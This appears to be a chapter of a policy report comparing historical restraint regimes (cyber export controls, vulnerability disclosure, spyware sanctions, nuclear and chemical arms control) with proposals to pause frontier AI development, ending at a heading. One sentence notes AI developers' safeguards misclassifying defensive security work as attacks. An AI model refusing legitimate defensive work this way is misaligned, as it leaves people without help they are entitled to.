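In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for "intrusion software" to its export control list. Journalists and researchers had found that European companies were selling surveillance programs to governments that used them against dissidents. The new controls covered products used to create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technical know-how for developing it. The drafters left the software itself off the list, partly because anyone who crossed a border with an infected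 laptop would otherwise have been exporting it.

The control on know-how alarmed security researchers. To convince a foreign manufacturer that a flaw is serious, they often have to explain how someone could exploit it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google objected that it might need thousands of licences, some just to discuss flaws with its own staff abroad. That autumn the computer company HP, citing the legal complexity of the new controls, withdrew its sponsorship of a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

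The Commerce Department dropped its draft, and American officials reopened talks with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The revised American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The strictness of the controls depended on the officials who issued the licences. Italy applied the controls from 2015 but still gave Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, a general export licence, which it withdrew only in 2016. The rules threatened people who repair software and did not reliably stop the companies they were aimed at. AI developers have a similar problem when their safeguards misclassify defensive work as an attack, as Hugging Face's staff discovered.

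### When a state keeps a flaw secret

An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Since 2010 the United States has had a formal procedure for this decision, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from about ten departments and agencies consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is to American spies and how likely others are to find it.

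The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it put through review. It did not give the total or say how long it had used any of them before disclosing them. American intelligence officials later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had held back after an earlier review.

Researchers disagree about how likely others are to find a secret software flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 working exploits and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at flaws reported in widely used software and estimated 15 to 20% a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is about 25% on RAND's estimate and 56 to 67% on the higher one. AI models that search for flaws have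 probably raised these odds.

In the best-known case, theft was the greater danger. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in a costlier attack that began in Ukraine.

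The warning gave defenders 59 days before WannaCry. Microsoft's patch protected computers from the stolen tool, but many organisations had not installed it. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable by 2017, but the agency would have given up a valuable source of intelligence.

The tools may also have spread without any theft. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after observing an American attack, which is a little like distilling an AI model rather than stealing its weights. A withheld capability can therefore spread if its owner fails to secure it, and sometimes just because the owner uses it.

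### Disclosure with a deadline

Private researchers have practised temporary restraint for more than twenty years. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the manufacturer and publishes it later, often after a fixed period. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a 45-day period in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has allowed 90 days since 2014. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

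The practice grew out of a dispute in the 1990s, when researchers who reported flaws privately often found that manufacturers ignored them or threatened to sue. Some researchers responded by publishing all the details immediately, which forced the manufacturer to act but also helped attackers exploit the flaw. A publication deadline gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw and a strong reason to do so.

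No treaty enforces this, but both sides benefit. The researcher gets public credit, often a cash reward and perhaps a better job, and only has to delay publication by a few weeks. The manufacturer avoids the embarrassment of having a flaw made public before it has a fix. Neither has to trust the other much, because the researcher can publish if the manufacturer stalls. They also expect to deal with each other again. A manufacturer that sues researchers will receive fewer reports, and a researcher who publishes too early will find manufacturers less cooperative.

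In January 2015, Google enforced its disclosure deadline by publishing a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to fix it. Microsoft complained that its customers would suffer. A month later, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that had already scheduled a fix. By Google's count, manufacturers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one of the 2021 flaws remained unfixed after both the deadline and the grace period.

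The practice doesn't restrain people who would rather sell a flaw than get credit for reporting it. Brokers who supply governments have offered more than $2 million for a single way of breaking into a phone. A government can also take advantage of the system. Since September 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the authorities within two days. Western analysts fear that China's intelligence services can use the flaws before anyone repairs them.

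AI developers can copy only part of this arrangement. Anthropic gave defenders time through Project Glasswing, much as a researcher gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw. But although the repair makes that flaw useless to every attacker, an AI model can still be used to look for others, however many it has already helped to repair.

### The Obama–Xi understanding

Hackers working for the Chinese state had spent years copying trade secrets from American companies. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers, and in the summer of 2015 officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions. On 25 September Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover spying for political or military purposes, which both countries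 continued. China made similar promises to Britain and the G20 within two months.

FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents announced their promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it. The prosecutions and public exposure may have made the hackers more cautious. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing scattered hacking units under central control.

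FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. If the real number had fallen from 100 a month to 50, and better concealment had reduced the share FireEye detected from 60% to 12%, its count would have dropped by 90%, from 60 to 6.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 the senior NSA official Rob Joyce said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the understanding. A month later US prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The threat of sanctions had helped produce the promise, but that threat probably lost much of its force once the United States imposed tariffs anyway.

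### Norms and a convention at the United Nations

Also in 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. States should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, for example, or knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report flaws responsibly. The General Assembly endorsed the norms in December 2015. That same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

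The UN has since set up a permanent body on cybersecurity between states, which was due to hold its first official meeting in July 2026. It can act only by consensus. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, warns in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) that this will make it very hard to adopt policies that reduce the risk. The Accord also cites an April 2026 warning in which agencies from ten countries accused hackers linked to China of working through large networks of other people's compromised devices. One hacking group that used this method had entered American aviation and water systems.

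States have been more willing to accept legal duties on cybercrime. The General Assembly adopted a convention in December 2024, and more than 70 states signed it in Vietnam the following October. It will take effect after 40 have ratified it. Members must outlaw acts such as hacking and help one another gather evidence. The convention sets no limits on a government's own intelligence services, which may be why so many governments could accept it.

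Human rights groups and technology companies fear that authoritarian governments will use the broad terms of the UN Convention against Cybercrime against critics. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord wants stronger safeguards in a protocol that states are due to start negotiating in January 2027.

### When one spyware company loses its customers

Governments that can't write their own hacking tools can buy them. Spyware secretly copies messages and other data from a target's phone, and some products can also switch on the camera and microphone. The spyware trade is a good test of restraint because governments have repeatedly restricted one supplier while others went on selling. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that governments had already moved from older suppliers, such as Hacking Team, to newer ones, including the Israeli companies NSO Group and Candiru.

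In November 2021 the United States put NSO and Candiru on a trade blacklist, so American companies needed a licence to export to them and could expect a refusal (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). That same month Israel cut the number of countries that could buy its companies' cyber tools from 102 to 37. The countries removed included Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had reportedly bought from NSO (SiliconANGLE, *Israel limits cybersecurity exports following sanction on NSO Group*, 2021).

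Israel gave no reason for restricting its exporters. The Record points to the American blacklist and to French anger over claims that someone had used NSO's spyware against President Emmanuel Macron. If the blacklist contributed, an American restriction helped lead Israel to impose its own.

Competitors then filled much of the gap. According to Globes, one that benefited was Paragon, an Israeli company with a more limited product. Others were Israelis who sold from abroad, where the defence ministry could not supervise them. Tal Dilian's company Intellexa, for instance, sold its Predator spyware from Greece and North Macedonia. IAPP's *Commercial spyware sales continue despite NSO Group blacklist*, a summary of a New York Times report, says that a dozen countries had used Predator since 2021 and that America's own Drug Enforcement Administration was secretly using spyware from another Israeli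 company, which had hired former NSO employees.

The United States later also imposed sanctions on Intellexa. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, by the security company Recorded Future, finds that Predator operations continued, with front companies helping to hide who was behind them. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes how resellers arrange deals that export controls would otherwise block. The resellers add 10 to 15% to the price of an exploit, or $100,000 to $150,000 for a $1 million tool, which most governments could easily afford.

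Suppliers have sometimes refused customers on their own initiative. The spyware maker Paragon cut ties with its Italian clients in 2025 after a scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists. Italy has several spyware makers of its own, so those clients probably had alternatives.

The sanctions hurt the companies they named. NSO has lobbied for years to get off the blacklist, and Candiru sold itself to an American firm for just $30 million in April 2025, according to *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). But the United States has not kept up the pressure consistently. In December 2025 it lifted sanctions on three executives linked to Intellexa.

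British intelligence estimated that about 100 countries had commercial spyware in 2026, up from 80 in 2023, as Arab48's *الاستخبارات البريطانية تحذر من اتساع سوق برمجيات التجسس التجاري* (2026) reports. The number might have grown faster without the restrictions, and some of the increase could reflect better intelligence. Even so, the restrictions seem to have changed who sold spyware more than how many governments could buy it.

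### What the Pall Mall Process has achieved

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring more of the market in cyber tools under common rules. Its first result was a voluntary code for governments, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025). Supporters promise, among other things, to consider human rights when they license exports, to oversee their own use of spyware, and to explore ways of excluding irresponsible companies from public contracts. Twenty-one governments backed the code at first, and 27 had by 2026.

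In November 2026 the process produced guidelines under which the companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14, including the United States, endorsed the text. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to follow them will have to come from governments, which buy the tools and license their export.

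Campaigners had asked for more, including a compulsory way to switch off a tool that a customer misuses. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that there was no clear way to track what countries were doing (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). A Ukrainian study cited by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord found little evidence that any government had changed its behaviour after signing the 2025 code. Seven signatories still had spyware companies or their equipment on their territory.

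In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Alexandra Paulus, a German security researcher, credits the drafting of the code with starting debates inside governments that had never discussed the subject. Others object that rules for the responsible use of spyware make it look normal. The process also leaves out tools that governments build themselves, so it would not have covered EternalBlue.

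Some of the countries most important to the spyware trade have yet to accept the guidelines. Greece, one of the countries from which Intellexa sold Predator, signed the 2025 code but is not among the 14 governments listed in Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*. Israel, where NSO, Candiru and Paragon began, is not on the list either.

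## The conditions under which restraint held

Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments for seven months although no law required it, while sanctions on spyware companies mostly led customers to buy from other sellers. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, explain such differences by whether restraint is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising governments find it. Feasibility depends on whether governments can draw a clear line, keep to it and check on one another, and on how many of them must agree.

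The history of nuclear, biological and cyber technology suggests seven conditions:

- Few capable actors: the group that could produce the forbidden thing soon enough to matter is small enough for all its members to take part.
- Detectable violations: others would learn of a violation before it gave the violator an advantage they could not undo.
- Distinguishability: an outsider can tell permitted from forbidden use of the technology.
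- Low value: everyone who has to hold back would lose little by it, because the thing is of little use to them or they have a substitute.
- A scarce input that can be controlled: production needs some material, machine or service that few suppliers offer and buyers cannot easily replace.
- Reciprocity: each party holds back on the understanding that the others will, and can resume if they do not.
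- Someone able to punish defection: a party or an outside authority can make a violation cost more than it gains, and is willing to do so.

Detection and distinguishability are easy to confuse. A satellite can detect a new factory without showing whether it makes fertiliser or explosives.

### Telling weapons from peaceful technology

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so dual use cannot by itself explain why some agreements fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the outcome depends on how easily outsiders can tell the military technology from its civilian counterpart (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it (integration). If outsiders cannot tell the two apart, the parties need close inspections. But if the technology is widely used, close inspections are dangerous, because inspectors looking for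 one forbidden use will also see many unrelated activities.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
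| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the combination of poor distinguishability and wide use a "dead zone". Satellites moved into it during the 1970s. Until then, American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty did not provide for inspections of satellites. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and the American and Soviet economies had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

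The evidence for the dead zone is fairly thin. It consists of five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention in their favour because its lack of verification left it badly flawed. That is reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one support it. The theory also covers only agreements. Nixon gave up American germ weapons without inspectors, so a government or company can restrain itself in the dead zone, although it will struggle to prove to others that it has done so.

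### Inspections that reveal too much

Two governments that arm against each other could usually settle on the same balance of power at lower cost, but they rarely do. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the reason, because either could open its territory to inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle is that inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating may also help the other side plan an attack.

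In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, an agreement deters cheating when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater would forfeit. *G* is the gain from the new weapon compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

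Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least a third of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 20%, it has to catch seven eighths. Suppose also that catching more than 60% would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible when the chance of success is 10%, but not when it is 20%. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

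Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

American and Soviet negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles limited what inspections would reveal. They dropped the idea of inspections anywhere at any time and agreed to close monitoring of one missile factory in each country. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it.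 But Britain refused inspections of land and air forces between the wars, partly because they would have exposed how weak its defences were.

The model assumes that a party caught cheating faces consequences. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on other countries' violations because it wants to protect negotiations. If that is right, better monitoring would deter cheating less than the model implies.

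### Fourteen cases compared

The scores below are rough judgements, and a historian could reasonably change several of them. "Low value" means low for everyone whose restraint mattered.

| Case | Few actors | Detectable | Distinguishable | Low value | Scarce input | Reciprocity | Punisher | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Failed |
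| Fission embargo, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes (journals) | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Lapsed after three years |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Held among members |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly held |
| Nixon on germ weapons, 1969 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | United States held back |
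| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | No | No | Not to Moscow | No | Yes | No | Moscow cheated |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Carter on reprocessing, 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to the United States | Partly | No | Partly | Others continued |
| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Largely held |
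| Encryption export limits, 1990s | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Eroded |
| Deadlines for disclosing flaws | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held among participants |
| Obama–Xi understanding, 2015 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Lapsed by 2018 |
| Spyware blacklist, 2021 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | New sellers |

Restraint held fully or mostly in seven of the fourteen cases. In all seven, the parties gave up something they valued only a little or moderately. In each of the other seven, someone whose restraint mattered highly valued what was forbidden. Reciprocity was involved in six of the seven successes and three of the other cases.

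Easy detection did little by itself to make restraint hold. Violations were easy to detect in two of the successes and two of the failures. Everyone could read Joliot's fission paper in 1939 and see the French reprocessing plants after 1977, but that stopped neither the publishing nor the reprocessing. Having few actors was no more decisive, since four successes and four failures had that advantage.

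### Two contrasting pairs

Nixon gave up biological weapons and Carter gave up reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Both were of little use to the United States, and each president hoped that other countries would follow. Most governments joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but Britain, France and Japan continued reprocessing. Ease of detection cannot explain the difference, because reprocessing plants are enormous and therefore easier to detect than germ weapons laboratories, which can pass for vaccine factories.

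How much governments wanted the technology better explains whether restraint held. The three reprocessing countries all wanted plutonium, while few governments wanted germ weapons. The Soviet Union did want them, and it violated the treaty banning them. The comparison is imperfect because Nixon could support a treaty that Britain had already proposed, while Carter had only an international study to offer.

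Atmospheric and underground nuclear tests are a closer comparison. In 1963 the same three governments considered both and banned only the tests they could reliably detect from abroad, which left out underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, a size that seismologists could detect easily. Arguments over how accurately seismologists could measure the explosions delayed that treaty's entry into force until 1990.

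Even in this case, restraint may have depended on how much the governments valued what they gave up, as well as on whether violations could be detected. The three governments lost little by giving up atmospheric tests because they could test underground instead. Also banning underground tests would have left them no way to test.

### Chemical weapons as a check

Chemical weapons offer a test of the pattern because none of the fourteen cases involves them, although Scharre and Lamberth drew partly on the history of poison gas for their criteria. Many countries have a chemical industry, and chemical weapons share ingredients with ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but is also one step away from mustard gas. Most armies have little use for such weapons because masks and suits protect trained troops. If a weapon's value matters most, a ban should hold widely but fail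 where a government has a use for gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 members to destroy their stocks. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its own, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, while its government was fighting rebels and civilians who had little protection from gas. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later concluded that it had used chemical weapons again.

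The seven conditions are a poorer guide to how members of the chemical weapons treaty check on one another. Members must declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit them. From the conditions, we might expect a treaty without inspections, like the one on biological weapons, because many countries are capable of making chemical weapons and military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe point out that chemical weapons have few military uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. Chemical companies were more worried about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on what inspectors could see.

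The companies also had a reason to support the treaty, because members restrict trade in the listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Inspection is also easier because an army needs tonnes of gas.

### Why the pattern may mislead

Low military value might explain most of the successes, in which case the other six conditions would explain little. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective, but they think it too simple to conclude that governments never limit useful ones. The caps on long-range missiles support their view. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers the treatment of nuclear and chemical weapons the best illustration of when governments want arms control. Both are horrifying, but only nuclear weapons seemed indispensable to the governments that had them.

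Explaining restraint by a weapon's low value risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to call a weapon useless once everyone has given it up. Nixon's decision is better evidence than most, because his officials judged the value of germ weapons before he renounced them.

The table also has only fourteen cases, while seven conditions that can each be present or absent allow 128 combinations. The scores reflect knowledge of how each case ended, and the cases are not independent, because the United States took part in nearly all of them.

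Successes are often easier to see than failures, because treaties are public and violations may stay secret for years. Anyone compiling the table in 1985 would probably have recorded the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. Successes can also be overlooked, because weapons that nobody built are easy to forget. One example is the 10,000-megaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller once proposed, which would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

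Restraint can also hold for decades and then end. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, mentions three abandoned treaties, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspections under that treaty stopped in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile and withdrew in 2019.

Favourable conditions help little if leaders do not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it, and finds that they are not. But politics can change quickly. In a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

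### How AI scores in 2026

The longer restraint has to last, the more developers have to take part. A handful of American companies are some months ahead of their Chinese rivals, so restraint for a few months would require only those American companies. Restraint for two years would require the Chinese companies as well, and a longer period would require many others, because falling training costs would make them capable too. For now, nearly all the companies that matter are under the authority of either the American or the Chinese government.

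Large data centres are easy to detect. One that trains frontier models can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. But photographs cannot show what the chips are calculating, and a developer would find it easy to hide the few chips needed to run a finished model.

The condition that AI meets best is a bottleneck in supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using this bottleneck to stop training runs above a set size. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. They admit that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improve.

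Nuclear inspectors have used the same figure for the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, 8 kilograms, for decades. If that amount fell threefold every year, as the compute needed to train an AI model to a given capability does in Barnett's slowest estimate, inspectors would be looking for less than 300 grams after three years.

Military and civilian uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. Ordinary companies and American intelligence agencies have used the same family of Claude models. Vaynman and Volpe expect that any sign of military use would be buried in a system's code, which no government would willingly show a rival, so they place AI in the dead zone. They suggest regulating how governments use AI rather than what AI they possess, but concede that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Péczeli (2024) likewise argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging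 technologies without limiting their development.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. This might help with autonomous weapons, but it would do little about a civilian model that can break into computer networks, which is dangerous even without military use.

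A rule can also apply regardless of purpose. The 1963 treaty banned every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, including peaceful ones, so nobody had to judge why a country had set one off. A limit on the size of all training runs would also remove the need to separate civilian from military models, but everyone would give up the civilian benefits of larger models.

Restraint is easier when the forbidden technology has little value, and AI meets this condition least well because it is extremely valuable. Companies earn billions from their best models, and governments expect AI to give them a military advantage. A technology's value depends partly on how dangerous people believe it is. Biologists readily gave up mirror bacteria because they thought nobody could control them, but AI developers and governments disagree about whether anyone could control very advanced AI.

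Reciprocity hardly exists yet. Each government can punish its own companies, but the United States and China can punish each other only with measures such as sanctions and export controls, which also harm the country that imposes them.

On these scores, AI most resembles nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a scarce input, civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, and a fairly small group of capable actors. The main differences are value and reciprocity. American protection lowered the bomb's value to several allies, and the treaty offered its members peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which countries that regulate frontier AI would share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to those that stay out.

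### Where each comparison breaks

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it is hard to detect, and that its progress is fast and uncertain. People also disagree about its risks, whereas nobody doubted after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Hatz answers that such differences can be useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They see no similar shared understanding about AI.

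Theft is another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could test a bomb whose design its spies had stolen.

Biology is a better guide to containment because germs and model weights are both easy to copy, but it is a poor guide to motives. Most armies did not want germ weapons, and the scientists who paused their research depended on a few public funders. AI developers depend mainly on customers and investors who want better models soon. The comparison with chemical weapons fails because inspectors look for tonnes of material, while a leading model fits on a portable drive.

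AI is more like nuclear technology while a developer is training a model, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, whereas a skilled programmer can write a cyber exploit on a laptop. Once the weights exist, cyber tools are the closest match, because anyone can copy a finished model in secret and use it for attack or defence.

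## Restraint offered on condition that rivals follow

A developer that fears its rivals can hold back a little, announce it, and hold back further only if they reciprocate. The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out this approach for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wanted the United States to take a series of small conciliatory steps towards the Soviet Union, a scheme he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

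Under Osgood's scheme, a government announces each step in advance, carries it out on schedule and asks for a response in kind. The request must make clear what would count as a response, and the other side must be able to see the step for itself. The step must also do the government little harm if nobody responds, and Osgood insisted that the United States keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the government tries a few more small steps, because a suspicious opponent may take the first one for a trick. Kennedy's 1963 test halt fits this description well, but Bush's 1991 cuts fit it less well because his first step was so large.

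Restraint in small steps limits what the first side to act can lose. Suppose two AI companies both want a twelve-week pause. A company that stops for all twelve weeks while its rival carries on ends up twelve weeks behind. If they instead take turns stopping for two weeks, and each checks that the other has completed its turn before stopping again, neither is ever more than two weeks behind. But this takes twice as long, and each company must be able to verify that the other has stopped.

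### Three kinds of condition

AI developers have attached three kinds of condition to their restraint:

- An if-then commitment depends on what the developer's own model can do. The Carnegie Endowment calls the ability that sets it off a tripwire.
- A commitment triggered by rivals' conduct depends on what other developers do. A company may promise to pause if they pause, or reserve the right to carry on if they do not, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional pledge.
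- A joint limit applies one threshold to several developers, who all agree not to cross it until they have met some safety requirement.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* combines all three. Under its scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the others are told and pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the ability and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds. Because its competitors pause too, a company does not fall behind by reporting a danger it has discovered.

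Commitments that depend on what rivals do can fail even if everyone is sincere. Suppose companies A and B each promise to pause once the other has paused. Both would rather pause together than race, and both keep their promises, but neither pauses because each is waiting for the other.

A public threshold can solve this. A and B could each promise to pause when any model scores 80% on the same hacking test, provided that the other has made the same promise by 1 March. Each can check whether the other has promised by reading its announcement, and both would then pause at the same time, when a model reaches that score. In the earlier assurance game, a company did better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If the threshold raises A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back from 40% to 70%, A's best choice changes from racing to restraint. The threshold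 would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where A gains by racing even if it is certain that B will stop.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

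### Anthropic's offer in June

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. They wrote that this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, though people still chose which problems were worth working on. In one regular test, a model tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

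Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. If developers could verify one another's conduct, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic thought that a pause by one company would accomplish much less and mainly change which company was in the lead.

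The offer was incomplete by Osgood's standards. It contained a request but no first step, and Anthropic did not propose a trigger, an end point or a judge. "Expect" is also weaker than "promise". Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* had called the offer a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejected the premise, citing the project's own research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

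Anthropic committed to researching how developers could verify a pause. The New Indian Express reported that Clark told the BBC the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

### The letter and the September essay

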